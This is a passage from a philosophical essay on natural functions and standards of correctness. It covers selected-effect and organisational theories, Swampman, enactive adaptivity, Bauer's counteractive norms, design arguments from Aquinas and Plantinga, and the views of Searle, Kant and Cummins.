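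Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an imaginary species, makes it harder to accept that usefulness determines content. A mutation causes some kimu to like red things, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents a place free of snorf. Yet if somebody planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk towards it. Pietroski concludes that the state just represents red. Papineau replies that this sounds obvious only because we imagine the kimu as having general-purpose vision like ours. If the state only ever got them away from danger, it would be less strange to say that it represents safety.

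These theories disagree less about performances than about representations. On Neander's account, the frog correctly detects a small dark moving thing when it sees the pellet, but its snap still fails, because snapping spread by feeding frogs and this snap doesn't provide food. Likewise, if following the light spread because it kept plankton away from predators, then plankton that a lamp draws towards feeding fish have made a mistake. But if the bacterium's swimming mechanism has the specific function of reaching oxygen, it succeeds when it takes the bacterium into water containing both oxygen and poison, even though the poison will kill the bacterium.

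Fred Dretske was less confident about a similar case. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down, away from oxygen that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the bacteria's internal magnets wrongly indicated a safe direction, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. For a time, Dretske concluded that there is no definite mistake unless a creature can learn new ways to detect the same thing. Papineau's method favours the first description, because following the field helped the bacteria only when it led them away from oxygen.

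### When a function lapses

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. If all past selection counted, the useless eyes of cave animals would still be for seeing, and penguins' flippers and emus' stunted wings would still be for flying. On their view, a trait's function can change. Feathers, for example, may have spread at first because they attracted mates, later because they kept animals warm, and later still because they helped with flight.

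Selection doesn't end once every member of a species has a trait. It can keep removing harmful mutations, which is why sharp eyes still have a function in hawks. If no mutations arise for a while, there is nothing to remove, and a strict version of the theory would imply that hawks' eyes have lost their function. Peter Schwartz suggests that in such periods a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. This is sensible, but it adds a condition about present usefulness to a theory that was supposed to depend on history.

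Critics also ask how recent the selection must be. There is probably no exact generation in which a cave fish's eyes stop being for seeing, just as there is no exact hair whose loss makes a man bald. But some cases are clear even though the boundary is vague. A fish born in the first year after its ancestors entered the cave has eyes for seeing, and one born a million years later doesn't.

### Functions acquired in a single lifetime

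No ancestor of the octopus encountered a jar, so natural selection can't have favoured twisting lids. Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction, as long as some things last longer than others because of what they do. He calls this differential retention. If the octopus gets the crab by twisting the lid, its brain may keep the connections that produced the twist and lose those that produced the useless pulling. Twisting then has the function of getting the crab, and a twist that turns the lid without opening the jar has failed.

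New states can also get functions from older systems. Papineau uses Millikan's example of a chameleon that sits on a branch and turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been. The colour still has the function of matching the branch, because chameleons inherited a system for matching whatever they sit on. A honeybee's dance can also direct other bees to a place no bee has danced about before. Papineau extends this to thoughts. Perhaps nobody had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it, but the thought gets its function from a system for combining simpler concepts.

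Garson's view risks giving functions to too many things. Hard pebbles last longer on a beach than soft ones because they are hard, but resisting the waves isn't a pebble's function. A defender could require that the things compete, so that one lasting makes another less likely to last, as may happen with connections in a brain. Pebbles mostly don't compete. The view needs some condition of this kind, because without one it would give the river functions too.

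Learning can also select for something other than what a teacher wants. The child with the misprinted table says that 7 × 8 is 54, and a teacher using the same table will tick her answer. Her habit then persists because it earns ticks, not because it gives correct products. If earning ticks is the habit's function, her answer meets the standard her learning gave her even though it is arithmetically wrong. Similar doubts apply to the language model that learned to repeat a popular falsehood.

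### Evolution that goes back and forth

The heart is an easy case because pumping blood helps an animal no matter how many others have hearts. Joshua Christie and colleagues (2022), including Griffiths, argue that philosophers have relied too much on cases like this. The value of many traits depends on how common they are, and traits also change the conditions that determine whether they are useful.

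Suppose some birds in a flock steal food and the rest find their own. Let p be the proportion of thieves. A thief gets 8 − 10p meals a day, because there is less to steal when more birds steal, and a finder keeps 5 − 4p.

| Proportion of thieves | Meals for a thief | Meals for a finder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 1 | 2.2 |

Stealing becomes more common when thieves are rare, because they do better than finders, and becomes rarer when thieves are common. When thieves make up 50%, a thief does no better than a finder. It is therefore too simple to say that stealing exists because it gets food, since it also got food in the years when it was becoming rarer, just not enough. Christie and colleagues accept that selected functions may explain some simple traits, but they think complicated cases are so widespread that the simple ones are of limited interest.

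The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Samir Okasha's reply that the problem is less serious if evolution usually settles into a stable balance. The flock settles into one. If the proportion of thieves falls to 40%, a thief gets 4 meals and a finder gets 3.4, so stealing becomes more common again. The food thieves get then explains why stealing persists. This reply wouldn't help with traits that rise and fall in endless cycles. Garson replied that Christie and colleagues had misidentified what functions are meant to explain. He argued that in the long debate about purposes in nature, we often need to cite a trait's recent or partial contribution, even if the full explanation is more complicated.

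Garson's reply is enough here, because a standard of correctness requires only an effect that helped to keep the trait in existence, not a complete history of the trait. A thief that snatches an empty shell has failed whether thieves are becoming more or less common. But if the history is very complicated, there may be no fact about which effect helped, and then this theory can't be used to determine what counts as failure.

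### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a duplicate of himself that came into existence by chance. In the usual telling, lightning strikes a swamp, and the molecules there happen to form an exact replica of a living man. Nobody designed or copied this Swampman, and he has no ancestors. He walks home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference.

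If functions depend on past selection, then Swampman, Davidson's imagined duplicate of himself that forms by chance, has organs with no functions. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines that a man has a heart attack just as such a duplicate of him appears, so both hearts fail. On this view, only the man's heart is malfunctioning, because the duplicate's was never supposed to pump. The duplicate's brain has no function either, so his first answer to 68 + 57 would be neither right nor wrong, whether he said 125 or 5. If intelligence also requires a standard of correctness, and selection is the only source of one, then Swampman isn't intelligent, even though he could give Davidson's lectures.

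Many philosophers find this incredible. Swampman would go to the fridge for a drink, and the natural explanation is that he believed, correctly, that there was beer in it. He might also have conscious experiences, if these depend only on the present state of the body. A tomato would then seem red to him, and that experience could already be accurate or inaccurate. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter pointed out the wider consequence that no heart would have a function if the world had come into existence five minutes ago, with false traces of a past. Boorse had similarly argued in 1976 that if we discovered that the first lions had appeared by accident, we wouldn't conclude that their organs had no functions.

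Millikan and Neander reject the intuition that Swampman would have thoughts from the start. They argue that we are used to inferring functions from appearances because nothing as intricate as Swampman arises in nature without selection. This habit misleads us in a case that would never happen. They also compare thoughts to water. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water is impossible, because water is H₂O. If having thoughts likewise requires a certain history, a Swampman with thoughts from the start only seems possible.

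Papineau prefers to leave the everyday concept as it is. He claims that in the actual world, everything that represents anything has a history of selection, and that an imaginary exception doesn't refute this, though he admits that a real Swampman would. Peter Schulte objects that if a Swampman with thoughts is even possible, then having thoughts can't be the same thing as having the right history.

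Papineau adds that nobody can work out how a complicated mechanism operates without asking what its parts are for. He compares this to studying a watch, where he thinks it would be pointless to insist that something could be a watch without a watchmaker, since every actual watch has one. This is good advice for studying brains or watches, but as Papineau acknowledges, it is a practical point. It shows that history helps us identify functions, but doesn't show that history is what makes something a function.

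Dropping the requirement of a history also creates a problem. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, points out that somewhere in the universe, atoms of gas must sometimes drift into the shape "1+1=2". If the right structure is enough for meaning, this pattern might be a true statement. A defender of Swampman can answer that Swampman's brain uses its states to guide what he does, while the gas does nothing with the pattern.

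Lalor proposes a compromise in which Swampman begins without thoughts but soon acquires them. Suppose a fly is buzzing around him when he appears. He waves at it and follows it with his eyes, and he would stop if it left. According to Lalor, feedback from the fly explains why the structures that track it persist, and a function needs nothing more. Lalor compares Swampman to somebody who rides a bicycle perfectly at the first attempt, and who is still riding it even though she hardly had to learn.

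Millikan and Neander deny that Swampman could learn anything. In their view, learning depends on simpler abilities, such as detecting the edges of objects, and these get their functions only from evolution. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so he could only "replica-learn". Lalor calls this chauvinistic. He seems to be right, since it is hard to see why selection across generations can give something a function if selection within a brain cannot. But Lalor may be too quick to credit Swampman with thoughts about the fly. In Swampman's first few seconds, feedback has not yet preserved any connection that would otherwise have been lost. On Garson's view, Swampman would get his first functions once his brain had strengthened some connections and lost others because of what they did.

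Learning can't give his heart a function, because learning didn't select it from among alternatives. But he will die if his heart stops, and some philosophers hold that this is enough for it to have a function, because the heart helps to maintain the body that maintains it.

### How arbitrary is a selected function?

Nobody chose pumping blood as the standard for hearts, and hearts would still have that function if everyone stopped caring about it. A selected function is therefore not arbitrary in the sense of being chosen at will or of depending on people's interests. A frog's heart has the same function in any country, whereas the drinks machine's standard changed when its owner moved it to Panama.

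Rival standards are more of a problem. History rules out thumping and the quoverfly rule, but it doesn't clearly settle the choice between food and flying insects, or show exactly when a cave fish's eyes stopped being for seeing. So the account only partly avoids this third kind of arbitrariness. But few rivals remain, and they agree about most cases. Under all four theories in the table, for example, snapping at a hand is a mistake.

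Swampman also casts doubt on whether anything in the system itself favours its standard, since he and Davidson are physically identical. Whatever makes pumping the standard for Davidson's heart but not for Swampman's must lie in the past, mostly before Davidson was born. It can still be a fact about Davidson, just as whether two women are sisters depends on their parents and not on how alike they look or what an observer decides. But it is less clear why ancestry should determine how well a heart is working now, when the animal that needs the blood is alive today.

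## Can a system set its own standard by keeping itself in existence?

An animal needs its heart to pump blood now, so perhaps the heart's standard of correctness comes from how the animal currently works. An early theory of this kind came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper on purpose that was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

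### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A clock doesn't qualify, because its hands aren't heading for any final condition, even though it serves a purpose for its owner. A gun doesn't qualify either, since somebody can just as well fire it at random, but a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the system responds to the remaining error in a way that tends to reduce it.

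A frog's snap doesn't meet this condition, because the tongue probably moves too fast for any signal from the fly to correct its course. The snap can still miss, so feedback can't be the source of every standard. A movement can also fail while feedback is guiding it. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum carries a glass of water to her mouth, her hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots further with each correction.

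A thermostat is a familiar example of negative feedback. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 16. The thermostat compares the setting with its sensor's reading and, because they differ by 4 degrees, turns on the heating. The difference shrinks as the room warms, and when it reaches zero the heating goes off. If an open window cools the room, the difference returns and the heating comes back on.

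A cup of tea left in a room at 20 degrees does something similar. Its temperature changes in proportion to how far it is from 20:

rate of change = −k × (temperature − 20)

Here k is a positive number that depends on the cup. The tea returns to 20 whether we heat it or chill it. A heating and cooling system whose power is proportional to the error follows the same equation, except that 20 is now the number on a dial. Nothing in the equation shows that 20 is a goal for this system but only the temperature where the tea ends up. The philosopher Mark Bedau made this objection to cybernetic definitions in general, arguing that they fail to separate goal-directed systems from physical systems that settle into equilibrium.

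Unlike the tea, the thermostat has one part that holds a setting, another that measures the temperature and a third that acts on the difference, so we can change where the room ends up by turning the dial. But this doesn't make 20 degrees in the room the thermostat's own goal. Its wiring only makes it reduce the gap between the dial setting and the sensor reading. If the sensor drifts and the room settles at another temperature, that is a mistake only because the owner wanted 20 degrees.

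Rosenblueth and colleagues partly conceded this when they described the goal as the final state "interpreted as the purpose". They thought that purpose was a physiological fact in people, at least, because someone who lifts a glass chooses the goal without choosing each muscle movement. But a thermostat's goal matters only to the owner. Nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays at 18 degrees all winter, whereas a heart that pumps too little blood deprives its own muscle of oxygen, along with the rest of the body.

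### Parts that maintain what maintains them

This loop is the basis of the organisational account of function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, hold that a part has a function if and only if three conditions are met:

- The part helps to maintain the organisation of a system.
- That organisation produces and maintains the part.
- The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

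The heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the tissues, removes their waste and steadies the body's temperature. This keeps the body alive, and the body feeds and repairs the heart. The body also produces lungs, kidneys and other organs that help maintain it in different ways. Wright's formula fits this case without any mention of ancestors. The heart is there because it pumps blood, since without that pumping the body and the heart would both die. So even Swampman's heart would have a function, and a cave fish's useless eyes would have none, even if its ancestors used theirs.

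The table applies the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Does it help maintain the system? | Does the system maintain it? | Is the system differentiated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart's pumping | yes | yes | yes | function |
| A heart too weak to pump | no | yes | yes | malfunction |
| A heart's thumping | no | yes | yes | irrelevant effect |
| Oxygen in the air | yes | no | yes | useful, but no function |
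| Burning in a candle flame | yes | yes | no | no function |

The weak heart and the thumping get the same three answers, so the conditions alone don't distinguish a failure from a harmless side effect. To separate them, Mossio and colleagues compare the individual with a class of systems that share a basic organisation. In the class that includes human beings, hearts contribute by pumping, so a human heart that can't pump has failed. But if a particular man belongs to that class because of his ancestry, the account depends on history after all. If he belongs because he resembles other people, we need to know how much resemblance is enough. Mossio and colleagues accept that the class depends on context, but think the standard isn't arbitrary once we fix the context. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence had a similar difficulty, since its scores were objective only once somebody had chosen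 a reference machine.

The account also counts more effects as functions than the historical one does. Mossio and colleagues allow that thumping might have a secondary function where doctors listen to hearts, because a diagnosis can help to keep the patient, and so the heart, alive. It seems to follow that a heart that pumped well but silently would be slightly defective there. They soften this result by calling pumping the primary function, since the body needs it even in its most basic way of staying alive. Eyes also have a function, although people can live without them, because a person who goes blind has to find new ways of getting about and getting food, and her body then maintains itself through a different organisation.

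### The candle flame

A candle flame also maintains the conditions it needs to exist. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises its wax fuel, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. If parts of a flame had functions, having functions would no longer be distinctive of living things.

The condition of differentiation is meant to prevent this. A flame contains many kinds of molecules, but in Mossio and colleagues' view they all form a single pattern, the flame itself, which contributes to its own survival in only one way. A living cell produces separate structures that contribute in different ways. Its membrane keeps the right concentration of chemicals inside, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement.

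Whether a flame lacks separate structures depends on how closely we look. It produces a pool of melted wax that supplies fuel and a column of rising air that draws in oxygen. Mossio and colleagues could reply that these are two aspects of one process, but a chemist could say much the same about a cell by describing it as one large reaction. Justin Garson has objected along these lines that the account fits many simple systems that don't seem to be alive. *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* takes up his objection and treats closure, the circular dependence between a system and its parts, as part of an effort to build very general models. That may be a sensible way to do science, but the person who builds a model partly decides how widely it applies, so this approach leaves us further from a standard that holds whatever anybody thinks.

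Mossio and colleagues hold that closure alone gives a system a norm, because the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. In their view, differentiation is needed only for the system's parts to have functions. So when a draught blows out a candle, on this account, no part of the flame has malfunctioned, but the flame as a whole has failed to meet its norm.

### Responding to danger before it is fatal

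Ezequiel Di Paolo belongs to the enactive approach, which tries to explain minds as a development of the way living things keep themselves going. In 2005 he argued that self-maintenance isn't enough to give a system its own standard. His reason was that a system either maintains itself or it doesn't, so self-maintenance can't explain how things could be going better or worse for a system that still exists.

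Suppose a bacterium dies if its energy reserve falls below 10 units. One bacterium has 40 units and is losing 2 a minute, so it will die in a little over 15 minutes. Another has 20 units but is gaining 1 a minute. Both are alive, so the idea of self-maintenance alone doesn't imply that the first is in trouble.

Di Paolo's solution was to add adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that take it towards the limits of its survival and changes that take it away from them, and it can turn the first kind into the second. A candle flame shrinks as its wax runs out, but it does nothing to find more. Many bacteria swim in short straight runs and then tumble, which points them in a random new direction. When conditions are improving, they swim for longer before tumbling, so on average they move towards food or oxygen. On the enactive view, a shortage of oxygen is bad for such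 a bacterium whether or not an observer judges it to be.

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) built this idea into a definition of an agent. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity in its interactions with them, and regulate that activity according to norms. A bacterium meets the second condition when it swims towards oxygen, but not when a current carries it there. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple forerunners of cells could meet all three conditions. They don't restrict agency to living things, but a thermostat wouldn't qualify, because regulating the room's temperature does nothing to keep the thermostat in existence. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes the change from physics to agency as one in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

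Adaptivity contains two possible standards, which give different verdicts on a bacterium that swims into water rich in both oxygen and poison. If the norm is whatever the bacterium regulates, it has done well, because it was seeking oxygen and found it, but if the norm is survival, it has made a fatal mistake. The enactive view needs the norm to be survival, since otherwise the bacterium is no better off than a thermostat that matches its dial to a faulty sensor. But a bacterium that can't detect the poison is then failing by a standard that has no direct influence on how it swims. Being subject to that standard is enough for the bacterium to make a mistake, but Ryle held that intelligence also requires the performer to apply the standard.

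### Salmon and stinging bees

Biologists attribute functions to some traits that do nothing to keep their owners alive. They count laying eggs as a function of a Pacific salmon's ovaries, though the salmon dies soon after spawning. They also count defence as a function of a worker honeybee's sting, though a bee that stings a mammal usually leaves the sting and part of her abdomen behind and dies.

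Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function for the individual. They suggest that the organs have a function in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a line of descent or an ecological community. Individuals keep the larger system going, and it produces more individuals. A bee colony fits this description well, since workers defend the colony and it raises more workers. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno later argued in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011) that one definition could cover both kinds of function, because parents and offspring carry on the same organisation.

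This accommodates salmon and bees, but it introduces a rival standard. A salmon that turned back and spent several more years in the sea would succeed at maintaining itself but fail to maintain its line of descent. The idea of self-maintenance doesn't determine whether to judge the salmon by the first standard or the second. Mossio and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that they didn't yet have a worked-out theory of the larger systems.

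Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez drew a more damaging conclusion in 2016. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that once the loop has to run across generations, the organisational account has the same structure as a historical one. A salmon's eggs can't help produce the ovaries they came from, though they may help produce a daughter's. The daughter's ovaries therefore exist because earlier ovaries, in other fish, produced eggs, which is the kind of explanation that historical accounts give. We can extend the argument to hearts. Blood leaving the heart takes a moment to reach the heart's own muscle, so a heart is alive at noon because of its beats just before noon.

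The account does seem to rely on the past, but this needn't be a history of selection. Selection requires variants that did worse. If all salmon ovaries had always produced eggs equally well, no kind of ovary would have spread at the expense of another, but ovaries would still exist only because earlier ovaries had produced eggs. The history that matters for a heart is also very short and belongs to the animal itself. If we were puzzled by how remote ancestors could set the standard for a heart today, replacing them with the last few heartbeats is an improvement.

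### Is staying in existence a success?

A body dies if its heart stops. Saying that the heart has therefore failed treats death as the wrong outcome, and it isn't obvious what in the body makes it wrong. A tumour also maintains itself, by causing the body to grow blood vessels that feed it. Somebody who says that the heart is doing well and the tumour is doing badly may only be judging both by what is good for the patient.

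A defender can accept that the tumour is doing well by its own standard, since that gives nobody a reason to want it to succeed. She still has to explain why the standard should be persistence and not, say, decay. Her best answer is that a body's activities help explain why the body is still there to be judged, whereas decay doesn't sustain it. A diamond also persists, but it does so without doing anything, so it has no activity that could fall short.

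This answer identifies something about the system that favours one standard over its rivals, without which the standard would be arbitrary. It doesn't show that persistence is good, even for the system that persists. Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, denies that persistence is literally a norm. Organisms and their lines of descent either continue or end, and Bauer finds nothing in nature that holds them all to a rule that they should continue.

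### Standards that something enforces

Bauer looks for norms where something enforces them. He distinguishes two ways of keeping a system stable. A preventative constraint stops the system from leaving a state, as a locked pen stops a sheep from wandering off. A counteractive constraint lets the system leave and then sends it back, as a sheepdog does with a stray sheep.

Suppose that a system in state A is equally likely to stay there, move to B or move to C at the next step, and that a counteractive constraint always returns it from B or C to A. If a is the share of its time that it spends in A, it spends a/3 in each of B and C. The three shares must add up to 1, so a is 60%. A constraint that prevented it from leaving, like a locked pen, would keep it in A all the time, but Bauer finds a norm only where there is correction. His reason is that judging something to be wrong normally gives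 people a reason to put it right. Counteractive constraints have a similar effect without anybody making a judgement.

The human body has many such arrangements. Sweating, for example, brings the body's temperature back down after it has risen. On Bauer's account, a high temperature is incorrect because the body tends to correct it. The harm it does only helps to explain why the body has a way of correcting it. Similarly, a flatworm out in the open is in an incorrect state because its light-sensing cells drive it back under cover. If we disabled those cells, being in the open would no longer be incorrect, although a predator would be just as likely to eat the worm. Bauer admits that this is counterintuitive.

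Heatstroke is a harder case for Bauer. A patient's temperature may rise above 40 degrees while sweating slows or stops. If the body can no longer correct its temperature, his account seems to imply that nothing is wrong with it, even though the problem is now at its worst. Bauer could appeal to natural selection, which he regards as a counteractive constraint on whole populations. But that standard would apply directly to the population and only indirectly to its members. By his own reasoning, a population with too many males can be incorrect even though being male is neither right nor wrong.

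Under this account, the thermostat with the drifted sensor makes no mistake, because the norm becomes the 17 to 18 degrees that it keeps restoring. A river's flood, however, is apparently a mistake, because the slope of the land then drains much of the water back into the channel. Bauer accepts that there may be norms outside biology, and suggests that physicists and chemists rarely mention them because stable systems aren't the main subject of their sciences. That may explain how scientists talk, but a definition under which rivers make mistakes probably doesn't capture what a mistake is.

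### Direction from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock explain a thing's goal-directedness by what surrounds it instead of what goes on inside it. In their theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goal-directed things sit inside a larger "field" that directs their behaviour without completely determining it. In a developing embryo, for example, the activity of certain genes varies from one region to another, and this gradient directs the cells within it. The theory would also apply to a bacterium in water where the oxygen increases in one direction.

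This approach has the advantage that the bacterium doesn't need to contain any picture of its goal, or to keep itself in existence by moving. McShea and Babcock intend it to cover non-living things as well as living ones. In 2025 the philosopher García-Valdecasas objected that it counts too many things as goal-directed to make sense of purposes in biology. The river, for example, seems to qualify, with the valley as the field and the sea as the goal, because gravity directs the water down the valley without determining the exact path of every drop.

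Even when a field clearly guides behaviour, following it isn't necessarily a success. When a lamp draws plankton towards feeding fish, the light explains where the plankton go. But to call their arrival a mistake, we have to consider what happens to them, or what following the light did for their ancestors.

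## Are natural purposes real standards, or do they need a designer or an observer?

Pumping is the effect of hearts that matters, whether we judge by selection or by self-maintenance. But a critic can accept everything biologists say about how hearts arose and how they keep animals alive, and still deny that a heart that stops has failed, any more than a stone that stops rolling has. Some critics think a heart can fail only if a designer intended it to pump. Others think it can fail only if an observer cares whether it pumps, and a few hold that nothing in nature malfunctions at all.

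### The archer and the arrow

Plato thought that living things aim at a good outside them, whereas for Aristotle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an animal's goal belongs to the animal itself. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas sided with Aristotle but still concluded that nature needs a designer. The last of his five arguments for the existence of God, known as the Fifth Way, goes like this:

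- Things that lack knowledge act for an end. We can tell because they act in the same way always or nearly always, and so reach the best result.
- Nothing that lacks knowledge can head for an end unless something with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
- So some intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends.

Koons, in *Design and Teleology*, argues for a designer by inference to the best explanation. He sees no contradiction in a thing having a purpose of its own without a designer. But he finds it striking that perhaps 10⁸⁰ particles fall into only a few dozen kinds, each with precise and uniform powers, and he thinks a creator best explains this. In his view, even the power of electrons to repel one another is directed towards a future result and so involves a purpose, as does the tendency of material things to reach thermal equilibrium.

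That would give a purpose to a cup of tea cooling to room temperature. The problem is that Aquinas infers an end from regularity. Electrons always repel one another, so an electron that does this correctly is no different from one that simply does it. Their uniformity might be evidence for a creator, but it isn't evidence that electrons are subject to a standard. Hearts do fail, but natural selection is another explanation for why they usually do what is good for the animal, and Aquinas had no reason to consider it.

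### Plantinga's design plan

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga holds that a belief can count as knowledge only if the faculties that produced it were working properly, by which he means working according to a design plan. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes such a plan as a list that pairs each circumstance with a response and a purpose. When you run upstairs, for example, your heart should beat faster to supply your muscles with oxygen. This definition doesn't assume that anybody drew up the plan, but Plantinga argues that no natural process could provide one. He concludes that anybody who believes that hearts can work properly has a powerful argument for the existence of God.

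Plantinga's main evidence against the selection account is a story about a Hitler-like dictator whose scientists induce a mutation in some of his victims. People who inherit it see almost nothing but a uniform light green, and they feel severe pain when they open their eyes. The dictator's men kill members of the persecuted group who lack the mutation before they can have children, so it spreads. Generations later, people have these eyes because the mutation kept their ancestors alive. The selection account seems to imply that the eyes are working properly and that a doctor who tried to repair them would be interfering with their function. Plantinga thinks this is plainly wrong.

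Graham, in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, doubts that the mutation would last, since people in such pain could hardly raise children. Plantinga had already answered that kinder citizens might shelter them. Graham's better objection is that the story is just as much a problem for Plantinga's own theory, which allows a thing to acquire a new design plan. If Plantinga reverses a circuit in his refrigerator to turn it into a food warmer, it works properly by the new plan when it heats the food. Likewise, the dictator's scientists redesigned their victims' eyes, presumably to cause suffering, so Plantinga's theory implies that the eyes work properly when they hurt.

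Graham also describes a version without a designer, where a burst of radiation causes the mutation and the killers spare the affected children because they enjoy watching the children suffer. In the first generation, the eyes are defective, because past selection favoured eyes that could see. After many generations of killing, the eyes acquire the function of keeping the killers away. Graham concludes that they work properly by the new standard and malfunction by the old one.

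This is more of a problem for his view than he suggests. He accepts that an organ can lose its function, as the eyes of cave fish did. By the same rule, the victims' eyes would eventually lose the function of seeing, and then they wouldn't be defective in any sense.

A better explanation of the horror is that the eyes cause people pain and keep them from seeing the world, which is bad for them whatever the function of eyes is. Graham cites a case from Michael Tooley that separates health from function. A virus destroys the mechanism in John's cells that makes him age. His cells no longer work as they were supposed to, but John is healthier than before. Similarly, a doctor might have every reason to repair the victims' eyes even if causing pain had become part of how those eyes were supposed to work.

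A designer's intentions can also fail to determine what a part is for. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, expects biologists to build living cells from non-living molecules, and he imagines an expert who has made hundreds. After hitting her head, she believes that the part that processes energy stores information, and that the part that stores information processes energy. She still remembers how to assemble the molecules, so she makes a normal cell. She intends the energy-processing part to store information, but Nguyen thinks that its biological function is to process energy, because the cell would die if it didn't.

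Plantinga could reply that Alice also intended to make a living cell, and that this intention covers whatever each part does to keep the cell alive. But then the cell's needs determine what the part is for, and Alice's beliefs about the part don't matter. The case also poses a difficulty for the selection account, because the cell has no ancestors.

### What gives the designer purposes?

If every purpose came from a designer who already had purposes, each designer would need an earlier one. A watch gets its purpose from a watchmaker, and perhaps the watchmaker gets hers from God. God's purposes then either come from another designer, and so on without end, or have no designer, in which case some purposes don't need one.

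This doesn't show that Aquinas contradicts himself, because his premise covers only things that lack knowledge. Plantinga's claim is likewise about the proper functioning of organs and faculties, and he can deny that God has any designed organs or faculties. But both replies allow a mind to have purposes that nobody gave it. We then need a reason to think God's mind could have such purposes but a human or animal mind couldn't.

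People who reject both God and natural purposes must also explain human purposes. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, observes that many naturalists after Darwin treated purposes in living things as a projection of our own, and took our own for granted. If minds are part of nature, something in nature must explain how a person's desire for a drink can be directed at a drink. That explanation may also apply to things much simpler than people.

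### Do we add the purposes ourselves?

John Searle accepted that minds have purposes, but he argued in the 1990s that the rest of nature contains only causes. Hearts pump blood, and animals die when the pumping stops. According to Searle, we call pumping the heart's function because we value survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and louder hearts would be better. He thought that definitions of function based on natural selection either mention only causes, which leaves out what makes something a function, or mention success, which relies on our values.

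William James had made a similar point in 1890, in a passage that Bauer (2007) quotes in *Normativity without Artifice*. James complained that Darwinians talk as if survival were "an absolute end", when in purely physical terms an animal's survival is no better than its death. Bauer adds that a thing can explain an effect without having that effect as its purpose. The Moon's gravity, unlike its magnetic field, explains the tides, but the purpose of that gravity isn't to raise them.

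Searle's example shows less than he thought. People who worshipped thumping would admire loud hearts, but their biologists would still find that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, regardless of what anyone values. The Moon, by contrast, isn't there because it raises tides. So a fact about hearts favours pumping over thumping, and this is enough for a standard that isn't arbitrary. But Searle seems right that no such fact makes pumping valuable.

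James also allowed that the intelligence judging an animal's reactions could be the animal's own. A thirsty dog wants water whether or not anybody is watching. So even if a standard depends on somebody's interests, those interests can belong to the creature itself, provided it wants things. This applies to bacteria only if they want things too.

Talk of natural purposes may be a useful fiction, like the picture of the atom as a tiny solar system. Koons objects that it leads only to more knowledge about purposes. But William Harvey reportedly got the idea that blood circulates by asking why the valves in veins let it flow only towards the heart. By asking about a purpose, he discovered where the blood goes, which we can describe without mentioning purposes. So even if such questions help biologists, that doesn't show that the purposes are real.

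### Kant's tree

In 1790 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that we can't do without the idea of purpose when we study living things. A tree produces other trees of its kind and builds itself out of what it takes in, and its leaves and branches maintain each other. The parts of a watch also fit together, but they don't produce or repair one another. Kant called organisms "natural purposes" because they produce and maintain themselves, and the organisational account of function develops much the same idea.

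Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, because human beings can't otherwise understand how such a whole could arise. He considered this a rule for our investigations, not knowledge of how nature works, so he didn't conclude that organisms really have purposes. He also thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by laws that no intention had arranged.

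Searle thinks hearts would have different functions if we had different values. On Kant's view, anybody with a human mind has to think of organisms as having purposes, whatever they value. This makes purposes less optional than they are for Searle, but they still depend on the observer.

Darwin removed much of the reason for Kant's pessimism by showing how organisms could become well adapted without anyone intending it. A follower of Kant can reply that we need purposes even to identify an organism. Koons quotes Georg Toepfer's claim that, without them, "the organism does not even exist as a definite entity". A frog replaces much of its matter during its life, and we may count it as the same frog because its parts keep doing the same jobs. But a candle flame also lasts while its matter changes, and we can identify it without supposing it has a purpose.

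### Can a heart malfunction?

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. This account explains how the body works, but not why it has a heart. A heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation, so on a strict reading it doesn't have the function of pumping and can't be failing at it.

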